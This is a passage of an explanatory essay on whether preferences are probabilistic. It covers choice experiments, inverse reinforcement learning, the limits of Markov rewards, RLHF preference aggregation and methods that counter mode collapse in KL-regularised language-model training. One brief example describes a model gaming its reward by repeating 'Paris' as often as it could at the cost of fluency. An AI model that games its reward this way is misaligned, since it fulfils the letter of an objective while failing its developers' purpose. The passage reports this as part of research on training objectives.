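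Participants asked for a real mixture 945 times, and their earlier choices had the same proportions in only 15% of those cases. Given the mixtures these participants chose, someone who drew each choice at random from the desired mixture would match it exactly only about 41% of the time, and would pick the same lottery all four times in about 25% of cases. The participants had picked the same lottery all four times in 61%. When participants' repeated choices had varied, they later asked for a single lottery about half the time.

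This is good evidence that people's varied choices are often not the mixture they would choose. The link between varied choices and closeness in value is weaker evidence that the variation is error, because the model of Fudenberg and colleagues also predicts more mixing when the options are close in value.

A softmax rule that applies a single temperature to expected payoffs cannot fit all the choices participants made. In one pair, they could have 98 tokens for certain or 103 for certain, and only 4 of the 103 people ever switched. Yet the expected values in that pair were closer than in some pairs where switching was common. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recognise that pairs like the one with certain payoffs are a problem for standard models of noisy utility.

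In their third experiment, 221 people online chose a coin toss 12% of the time when it was free and about 4% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Three-quarters of them never paid for one. Of those who noticed that questions were repeating, 84% said they had tried to be consistent.

How experimenters offer randomisation seems to matter a great deal. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, participants were given lists in which one option stayed the same and the other gradually changed, and they could randomise on every line. Most randomised in most questions, often over a wide range of values. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people may randomise over a wide range only because they do not know exactly where their preference switches.

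Newer versions of the original experiment have partly confirmed it:

- In Rome, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used new lotteries with 109 students. On difficult pairs, the rate of varied choices fell from 38% to 27% when the repetitions came in a row. On easy pairs it fell from 34% to 20%, so switching was much less confined to difficult questions than before.
- Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tracked the mouse movements of 49 students. They found switching in 84% of students when repetitions were far apart and in 65% when they came in a row. But on difficult questions, switching in one condition did not predict switching in the other, which weakens the case for a common cause.

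In the second of these experiments, students' mouse movements became much more direct after the first of three consecutive choices, as expected if they had made a plan. But movements were less direct on the trials where students switched, which could mean that some were still hesitating.

Adeney designed an experiment to separate the reasons people choose mixtures and found that random variation in choice explained most cases. Only a small proportion were explained by a preference for mixtures or by preferences too incomplete to rank the options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues nevertheless accept the results with consecutive repetitions as convincing evidence that people sometimes want to randomise when it is obvious that they can. They add that announcing the repetitions may have suggested to students that the experimenters expected varied answers.

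### What the experiments imply for Alice

The experiments show that varied choice is not always an error, because some people plan to mix their choices and a few will pay to do it. If someone really values the mixture above either option alone, the mixture is optimal for that person.

The experiments do not support Tolpin and Dobkin's broader claim that preferences in general are probabilistic. When participants in Zurich varied their choices but later asked for one lottery outright, their varied choices were an imperfect expression of a fixed preference, as the standard view holds. The experiments also provide little evidence about a wish for variety like Bob's at breakfast, because participants received no lottery's payoff until the end and so could not tire of one.

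A more direct test would be to offer Alice a free app that chooses a bar each evening, with a 55% chance of the first. If she wants the mixture itself, she loses nothing by following the app. If her tastes change from evening to evening and her visits follow them, the app will send her to the wrong bar almost half the time. If her visits to the second bar are errors, the app will repeat them at the same rate, and she would do better with one that always chose the first. Her record of past visits is the same in all three cases, so it cannot show that her habit is optimal.

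## What a single reward function leaves out

Suppose Alice follows the app happily and wants the 55/45 mixture. Writing her preference as a reward could still lose part of it, and so could having an agent maximise that reward. The first step loses nothing for one person who fits Tolpin and Dobkin's model, because the softmax rule at temperature 1 turns Alice's rewards of 0.20 for the first bar and 2.20 for meeting Bob back into probabilities of 0.55 and 0.9.

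### Scale and strength of preference

If Alice maximises the same rewards, the proportions are lost, but her choices still partly reflect how strongly she feels. She goes to the first bar unless the chance of finding Bob there drops below 45%. If her wish to meet him is weaker, with a reward of 1.10, this threshold falls to 41%. The thresholds depend on the ratio of the two rewards, so her choices take account of how much she cares about Bob compared with the bar.

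The overall scale has no effect, so making both rewards ten times as large does not move the thresholds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists multiplication by a positive constant among the few changes to a reward that never alter the ranking of policies by expected return.

Tolpin treats the scale as strength of preference. A standard theorist can answer that, for someone who ranks gambles by expected return, no choice between gambles depends on the scale. That is right, but Alice wants the mixture, so she doesn't rank gambles that way.

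### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The scale is one of several things an observer cannot learn by watching a maximiser. The owner of Rawat's machine, who maximises expected return, keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. Even an observer who knows all the other rewards can't tell from this what a worn machine earns. Any figure below 0.43 makes replacement the best choice, so 0.2 and −100 fit equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that if the observer sees every optimal action in every state, the behaviour fits exactly those rewards that make the same actions optimal.

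An observer can learn about rewards from the owner's mistakes. Suppose the owner values each action by the return from taking it and then following the best policy, and chooses by the softmax rule at temperature 1. This owner replaces a worn machine 56% of the time if the machine earns 0.2, and 81% of the time if it loses 1. The observer can therefore infer what a worn machine earns from how often the owner replaces it.

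Some ambiguity remains. The reward may depend on which state an action leads to, and softmax behaviour does not reveal how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Nor does it reveal potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole task these additions cancel, except for a constant that depends on the starting state. Let Φ be −10 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. Keeping a good machine then earns 6.5 on average instead of 1, and replacing a worn one costs 9.5 instead of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, both the optimal owner and the softmax owner behave exactly as before.

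This ambiguity is harmless while the problem stays the same, because both sets of rewards rank all policies identically. It matters when someone uses the inferred rewards in a different problem. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, the original rewards still favour replacing worn machines, but the altered ones favour keeping them for ever. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard methods cannot guarantee even the right optimal policy if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change, however slightly.

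Tolpin and Dobkin describe the multiplicity of rewards as a famous paradox of inverse reinforcement learning, and they expect it to disappear once the observer infers preference distributions instead. Their own model has the same difficulty. When Bob goes to the first bar on 55% of evenings, an Alice with p = 0.55 and m = 0.9 goes there 60% of the time, and so does an Alice with p = 0.60 who doesn't care about meeting him. A Bayesian observer's posterior would be spread over both explanations, which captures the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. More varied evidence would help tell them apart. If Bob started going to the first bar on 90% of evenings, the first Alice would go there 88% of the time and the second still 60%.

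### What the assumed noise contributes

An observer can also ask people to compare outcomes. Skalse and colleagues found that a judge who makes softmax errors reveals more than one who never errs. If three outcomes are worth 3.5, 1 and 0, a perfect judge reveals only their order. A judge with softmax errors at temperature 1 prefers the middle outcome to the worst 73% of the time and the best to the worst 97% of the time, and the observer can work out the sizes of the gaps from these percentages.

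When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. A 30% chance of a reward of 3.5, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 1.05, which is slightly better than a certain reward of 1.

But these sizes depend on how we assume errors are distributed. Under another common model, Thurstone–Mosteller, which assumes that people's errors follow a normal distribution, the same 73% and 97% imply that the best outcome is worth only 3.07 times as much as the middle one. The gamble is then worth 0.92, less than the certain outcome. Asking the judge to compare the best outcome with the middle one would help distinguish the models, since softmax errors predict a preference for the best 92% of the time and normal errors 90%, but it would take around five hundred such judgements to do so with reasonable confidence.

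Skalse and Abate worked out which mistaken assumptions about behaviour are harmless, given unlimited data.

| What the observer assumes | Harmless errors when only the best policy matters | Harmless errors when the ranking of all policies matters |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum-entropy choice | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong temperature |
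| Perfect optimality | None | None |

An observer who wrongly assumes softmax choice can therefore still learn which bar Alice likes better, as long as she goes to it more often. A wrong temperature only rescales the inferred rewards. This doesn't change what a maximiser would choose, but it makes any estimate of how strong her preferences are unreliable.

None of these methods is robust to a wrong discount factor. This is a realistic worry because the methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls with delay, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. However, these are worst cases, which can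 involve rewards as contrived as the altered ones for the machine. An observer with good prior knowledge of what machines earn could rule many of those out.

Learning the error model from the same behaviour does not solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that when an observer infers the rewards and the error model together, some badly wrong explanations always fit, even if the observer favours simple explanations. Alice's record, for example, fits a woman who prefers the second bar but usually picks the wrong one.

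### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

So far, the preference could be expressed as a reward, even if an observer could not find that reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state.

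Bob's meals can illustrate the second example. Suppose he wants eggs at one meal and porridge at the other, and does not mind which comes first. If each meal has its own reward, the day's totals satisfy

(eggs, porridge) + (porridge, eggs) = (eggs, eggs) + (porridge, porridge)

because each side contains all four possible meal rewards once. If the two mixed days both earn the maximum, the two monotonous days must earn it too. It is also impossible for both mixed days merely to earn more than both monotonous ones.

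Replacing rewards with probabilities for each state does not help. If Bob tosses a fair coin at each meal, he has the same dish twice on half his days. The policy posterior also fails, because it exponentiates the totals and so cannot make both mixed days more probable than both days with a repeated dish. As with his breakfasts, including his last meal in the state solves the problem, because an ordinary reward can then express the goal.

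Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a designer would face a task with no suitable reward.

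Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly when a reward of this kind exists. They start from preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A matching reward and discount factor exist if and only if the preferences satisfy the independence axiom and four other conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
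- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

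The discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

Bob's wish for two different meals breaks the last condition. He prefers porridge after eating eggs and eggs after eating porridge, but multiplying by a non-negative factor cannot reverse a preference.

Alice's budget makes her preferences inconsistent with independence. Going to the first bar every night costs 10 an evening, more than her limit of 5.5, so she prefers going to the second every night. Mixing each plan equally with going to the second bar turns the first plan into a fair coin toss between the bars and leaves the second unchanged. The coin toss costs 5 on average, which is within her limit, and earns 0.1, while the second plan earns nothing. She therefore prefers the coin toss, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues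 give a similar example, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when a Markov reward can capture goals that involve several objectives, risk, or what the agent could do.

If Alice wants each evening's choice to be random, her preferences also violate independence, so no reward can represent them, however much information the state includes. If she only wants a varied month, a reward that depends on her recent evenings can represent that.

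### One reward for many people

Developers of language models often ask many people to compare pairs of answers, fit one reward function to the results and train the model to maximise it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, applies the softmax rule to each pair.

Suppose 55% of users prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B. The fitted rewards differ by 0.20, as Alice's did, and a model that maximises them always gives answer A. Under the softmax model, Alice's frequencies measured how strong her preference was. But in a crowd, the same gap can arise because everybody is nearly indifferent, or because 55% strongly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B.

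Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to US colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

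Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2. But users prefer the alternative in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward for mentioning the grant is 1.39 lower.

With more than two answers, the fitted reward can even favour an answer that the majority likes less than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative. Suppose 55% of users rank the answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A's average share is 55%, while B's is 72.5% because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted reward therefore favours B, although it would have favoured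 A if people had compared only A and B.

This also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters all pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which standard each rater had used. The method detected the conflict between the two standards. Penalising answers with widely spread scores then greatly reduced how often the reward model gave higher scores to answers that broke the safety rules. The final score is still a single number, but it takes the disagreement into account.

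### Preference cycles

When users disagree, every answer can lose a majority vote to some other answer. Suppose a third of users rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. All three answers have the same Borda count, so their fitted rewards are equal and maximising reward doesn't favour any of them.

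*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops the reward and keeps the pairwise preferences. It sets up a game in which each player picks an answer, and the payoff is the share of people who prefer that answer to the other player's. The goal is to find the policy with the highest payoff against its strongest rival. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. For the three equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no rival policy is preferred to it more than half the time.

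Slightly unequal groups show the difference from reward maximisation.

| Share of users with each ranking (ABC, BCA, CAB) | Reward maximiser | Nash policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 33⅓%, 33⅓%, 33⅓% | Any answer | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 35%, 33%, 32% | Always A | 36%, 30%, 34% |
| 33%, 35%, 32% | Always B | 36%, 34%, 30% |

In the second row, the maximiser always gives answer A, although 65% of users prefer C. Moving 2% of users from one group to another makes the maximiser always give B, but changes the Nash policy only slightly. Munos and colleagues give a similar example and argue that the mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences.

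In the second row, fitting a single reward function loses information about users' preferences. 67% of users prefer A to B, but the fitted rewards imply 50.3%. Sampling from these rewards with the softmax rule gives a mixture of about 34%, 34% and 32%, which restores the variety but not the cycle in the preferences.

Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call the Nash policy a maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the name "von Neumann winner". A maximal lottery need not be random. When 55% prefer A and 45% prefer B, it always picks A, as reward maximisation does. Nash learning therefore protects against a majority that prefers something else, but it does not give each group its share by reproducing the 55/45 split.

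The mixture also does not satisfy more people on average. In the second row, always giving answer A gives 35% of users their favourite, while the mixture gives 33% theirs, which is consistent with the linearity argument. The mixture is better only if the aim is to avoid losing a majority vote to some alternative.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) develops another algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the equilibrium approach to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Both papers motivate the approach by noting that human preferences need not be transitive. Cycles are therefore possible, but the practical benefit of mixing will depend on how often they occur among the answers a model might plausibly give.

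### Replies in defence of a single reward

Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. If so, a group whose collective preferences form a cycle has no single goal until someone decides how to weigh its members, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that rewards can express goals. If users could report their utilities on a common scale, a designer could add them up, and some fixed answer would have the highest total. But the data usually contain only comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' results show that fitting a reward to comparisons combines users' preferences by Borda count, whether or not the designer intended it.

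For most chatbot answers, a simpler solution is to include the user in the state. The reward for answer A can then be high for the 55% of users who prefer it and low for everyone else. A deterministic policy satisfies everyone by giving each user the answer they prefer, while always giving A satisfies 55% and a random 55/45 split satisfies 50.5%. This requires knowing or asking which kind of user is in the conversation, but it doesn't require randomising.

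Knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to settle the choice when one outcome must serve them all, as when a town chooses a bridge design. If its residents form the three-group cycle with shares of 35%, 33% and 32%, then 65% of them will still prefer design C to design A after everyone's ranking is public. The town could draw the design by maximal lottery, or use Borda count and build A.

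## Language models trained to maximise reward or to match a distribution

A language model starts out as a probability distribution over texts, which it learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of writing. Reinforcement learning then makes texts with a high reward more probable. A chatbot answers the same question thousands of times and can vary its answers, so developers have to decide how much of the original variety to keep.

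Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in 2022 that the usual training method is Bayesian inference, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it. Control as inference has the fewest difficulties in this setting, because when a model writes a text on its own, the only randomness is in the model's own choices. The optimism that misled the driver at the gate therefore can't arise.

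### What the KL penalty does

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model writes the text x, π(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward. If training maximises only the expected reward, then by the linearity argument the ideal model writes only the text with the highest reward, or any mixture of texts that tie for highest. Korbak and his co-authors call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model had tried every possible text.

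In one reported experiment, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. After training, the model repeated the word as often as it could, though one mention was enough for the full reward. A well-written sentence about Paris would have earned the same reward, but the objective included nothing to keep the model fluent.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The objective becomes

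[the average of r(x) over texts from π] − β × [KL divergence of π from π₀]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Three steps show which model is best under this objective.

1. Written out, the objective is the average over π of r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)). This equals −β times the average of ln[π(x) ÷ (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].
2. Let π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. The objective is then β ln Z − β × [KL divergence of π from π\*].
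3. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is π\*.

This target is a posterior whose prior is the original model. The factor exp(r(x)/β) corresponds to Levine's optimality variable, and β is the temperature. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the special case in which the prior gives every text the same probability.

One can also move the penalty into the reward, which becomes r(x) + β ln(π₀(x)/π(x)). Unlike an ordinary reward, this one depends on the model's own current probabilities, so a mixture of texts can be strictly better than always producing any one text.

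Korbak and his co-authors separate choosing a target distribution from finding a way to approximate it, two decisions that the usual description combines. Training with a KL penalty is one way to approximate the target. Another is filtering, in which the developer discards any offensive text and samples from the model again. Filtering gives exact samples from the original model's distribution conditioned on passing the filter, without retraining the model, but each answer takes more computation.

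They also point to a method called generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet gives comparable results. They argue that the success comes from distribution matching, since it works without reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning fails without it. This is a good argument that matching a target can keep a model fluent and varied, but it doesn't settle whether the original model's mix of texts is the right one to keep.

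### The exchange under the post

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied when Korbak posted the argument on a forum. He agreed that choosing a target and approximating it are separate problems, but thought that training should often end with no randomness at all. He argued that the best action isn't random, so the model should give whichever output it believes is best. He saw no particular reason to expect that staying close to web text would produce the right variety when someone wants ten different samples from ten parallel runs. He would put diversity into the reward, and he regarded closeness to the original model as a shortcut. He thought the penalty was useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

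Christiano accepted that randomness can help when a model makes several attempts at a problem with no memory of the others. But he thought the correct reward in that case would be for solving the problem when the earlier attempts had failed. Under that reward, an output is worth less the more it resembles the earlier ones, so maximising the reward would still preserve some randomness.

Another commenter disagreed and expected that feedback on hard tasks, such as telling the truth, might never be good enough to maximise. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores one bizarre text 1 point above every good answer, and the original model would write that text once in a million times. A pure maximiser writes it every time. With β = 0.1, the target gives it a probability of only about 2%, but lowering β to 0.05 raises this above 99%, so the protection is limited. The same commenter added that if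 the aim is a model that predicts the world well, a conditioned version of the original predictor is exactly what one wants.

When a reader asked about models that query a search engine or talk with a person, Korbak replied that the right target depends on what the model is for. He said a decision-maker should arguably settle on one best action in each situation, while for a model meant as a store of knowledge and common sense, closeness to human writing may have value in itself. Korbak concedes a good deal to Christiano here, since the choice of target now depends on the model's use rather than on the mathematics of the penalty. One participant objected that the post had not made this motivation clear or justified its claim that collapse is bad even when the model collapses onto the truly best output.

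### How a small reward gap removes an answer

The formula for π\* also shows how varied a perfectly trained model would be. Suppose the original model gives one good answer 60% of the time, another good answer 30% of the time and bad answers otherwise. Dividing one target probability by the other removes Z:

π\*(first)/π\*(second) = (0.6/0.3) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the ratio stays at 2:1 whatever β is. If the first answer's reward is 0.1 higher and β = 0.1, the ratio is 2e:1, or about 5.4:1.

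| β | Equal rewards | First answer better by 0.1 | Second answer better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:1 | 2.2:1 | 1.8:1 |
| 0.1 | 2:1 | 5.4:1 | 1:1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2:1 | 44,000:1 | 1:11,000 |
| 0.001 | 2:1 | 5 × 10⁴³:1 | 1:10⁴³ |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the target itself is often the problem. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. With a penalty that weak, a slight preference for one of two excellent answers eliminates the other. Better optimisation or more computing power would not help, because a model that no longer gives the second answer has learned its target correctly.

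*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer available to the original model keeps a non-zero probability. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ also meets this condition, and it will never appear in practice.

The column for equal rewards covers most training on mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the original model gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, so does the target, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. By that standard, many models had collapsed before reinforcement learning began. A model that reached this target would be just as varied in its correct answers as the original.

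GX-Chen and colleagues also show that a common rule of thumb about the direction of the divergence holds only for models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. According to the rule, reverse KL, the usual kind, which averages over the trained model's own texts, makes the model settle on one peak of the target, while forward KL, which averages over the other distribution, makes it cover all the peaks. A model flexible enough to match the target ends up with the same distribution either way.

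Using forward KL for the penalty changes the target itself, to

βπ₀(x) ÷ (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the original ratio. With unequal rewards the direction matters more than their conclusion suggests. If the two good answers earn 1 and 0.9, bad ones earn 0 and β = 0.001, the ratio is about 330:1, compared with 5 × 10⁴³:1 for the usual penalty. Someone who drew a thousand samples would still see the second answer about three times.

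Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), starts from the mix they want and works out the rewards that produce it. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and chooses as the anchor the good answer that the original model gives most often. Every good answer y then earns

[the anchor's reward] + β × ln(π₀(anchor)/π₀(y))

With β = 0.1, the second answer in the example gets a reward of 1 + 0.1 × ln 2, or about 1.07. The added reward exactly offsets the original 2:1 ratio, so the target gives both answers the same probability. MARA first specifies a target distribution, as Korbak and his co-authors wanted, and uses it to put diversity into the reward, as Christiano wanted.

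An even split still needs justification, because it ignores differences in reward above the threshold and depends on what counts as one answer. If one method of proof can be worded in a thousand ways and another in ten, splitting the probability equally among wordings gives the first method 99% of it.

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked one of Alibaba's small Qwen models to produce 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

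On open-ended chat prompts, MARA scored higher than GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. Under a reward model not used in training, MARA's answers averaged 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA also produced more distinct kinds of answer, averaging 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, but a measure of differences in meaning did not improve. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules and the existing method found 6,569.

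The test with two numbers doesn't fit the diagnosis in the paper's title very well. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target distribution kept the original ratio between their probabilities. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something other than the target eliminated one of the numbers.

### Correct answers that training loses by chance

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, attribute the loss of diversity to the small number of answers that a model samples at each step. In an extreme version of training, a model starts out giving one answer two-thirds of the time and a second answer the rest of the time. Each round, it draws eight answers and resets its probabilities to match them. The average proportions over many runs stay the same, but within each run the sampling error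 in one batch carries over to the next, and an answer that is missing from one batch never comes back. The chance that two answers from the same model differ falls from 44% at the start to an average of 12% after ten rounds. Eventually only the first answer is left in two-thirds of the runs, and only the second in the other third.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated a more realistic version with 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 represented two correct methods with the same reward and initial probability. Their probabilities drifted apart, generally faster with groups of 8 samples than with groups of 32, although they would have stayed equal with unlimited samples. The researchers also did a further 900 runs, some of which started with unequal methods. In 832 of the 900, one method's expected number of samples per group fell below one, and only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the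 next 200 updates.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed the same loss of variety in a very small language model that learned to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and then kept losing variety until it gave only one path for each pair of points. Further training at that stage lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step, kept both variety and high training accuracy when every step had its own reward, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when only the complete path had one.

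Developers can tell whether training missed its target or the target was badly chosen. They know the original probabilities and the rewards, so they can calculate the target ratio between the probabilities of any two answers and compare it with the trained model's ratio. If two equally rewarded answers have gone from 2:1 to 50:1, training has missed the target, and larger samples might help. If the more probable answer has a reward 0.1 higher and the ratio has gone from 2:1 to 5.4:1 at β = 0.1, training has worked as specified. To get a different ratio, developers would have to change the reward, the penalty or the original model.

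In larger models, researchers usually look for lost variety by comparing pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that pass@k often falls while pass@1 rises when models are trained on checkable problems, and calls this a central paradox of such training.

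Li, Galhotra and Cardie found more mixed results. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, GRPO raised pass@1 from 46.9% to 52.7% but lowered pass@8 from 77.6% to 75.5%. Averaged over six tests, however, pass@8 rose slightly, from 44.2% to 45.4%.

Their own method stores varied correct solutions from the original model and retrains on a solution only when it has become less likely than it was under that model. The method raised average pass@8 to 46.9%, with almost the same pass@1 as GRPO (24.9% compared with 24.8%). It can preserve only solutions that the original model already produces.

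### Entropy can fall without losing correct answers

Entropy is a less reliable sign of lost variety than pass@k. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separated a model's total entropy into three parts. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer, then

total entropy = [entropy of being right or wrong] + ρ × [entropy among correct answers] + (1 − ρ) × [entropy among wrong answers]

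Wrong answers are usually much more varied than correct ones. Suppose the entropy is 20 among correct answers and 60 among wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time has a total entropy of about 45. If training raises its accuracy to 90% without changing the relative probabilities within either group, the total falls to about 24, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update preserves the relative probabilities of answers with the same reward, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. They still accept that some loss of variety is real, since a shift from wrong answers to correct ones can't explain a fall in pass@k. They attribute this loss partly to sampling noise that accumulates over many updates. In one experiment, they gave every sampled answer a reward of −1, which one would expect to push probability away from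 common answers. Entropy still fell on average, as their theory predicts, so the reinforcement of common answers cannot be the whole explanation.

They then designed a penalty that applies only to changes in the mix of correct answers and does not penalise the model for dropping wrong ones. In training on mathematics problems, it gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved the mix about equally well. A model trained with no penalty did best on problems similar to its training set but collapsed severely on a much harder set.

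### Training that aims at a wider distribution

Some newer methods make the target distribution explicit. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present theirs as a shift from maximising rewards to matching their distribution. It borrows from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. The target is proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(15 × r(x))

with the rewards rescaled within each group of answers. This is the posterior of Korbak and his co-authors at a temperature of 1/15, so FlowRL differs from ordinary training with a KL penalty mainly in how strongly it weighs the reward and how it approximates the target. A correction for the length of answers also alters the target. Taken literally, it multiplies the reward term by the number of word fragments, which makes the target far more concentrated.

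FlowRL improved average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, an older standard algorithm, and its answers were more varied. Because the score was accuracy per attempt, the gain is evidence that variety helps a model to learn, which defenders of the standard view accept, but it gives little evidence about whether the finished model should be random.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so remains prone to settling on one solution. Their method, DMPO, applies the softmax rule to the rewards within each group of sampled answers to get target proportions, and penalises the model when its own proportions differ from them. They tested it on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared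 with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%.

Their explanation conflicts with the finding that a flexible model reaches the same target in either direction. The direction may still matter in practice, where training stops early and each group contains few answers. But DMPO can't restore an answer that no longer appears in any group.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-return objective, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which reinforces rare good outcomes more strongly. Outcome probabilities then become proportional to rewards, so two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would appear 53% and 47% of the time if all other answers earned nothing.

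*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that follows the approach Christiano preferred. The method assigns the model numbered roles and has each role answer the same prompt. An answer earns extra reward for differing from the most similar answer in the group, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers. Without a role number, the model responds in the ordinary way, which suits questions with one right answer.

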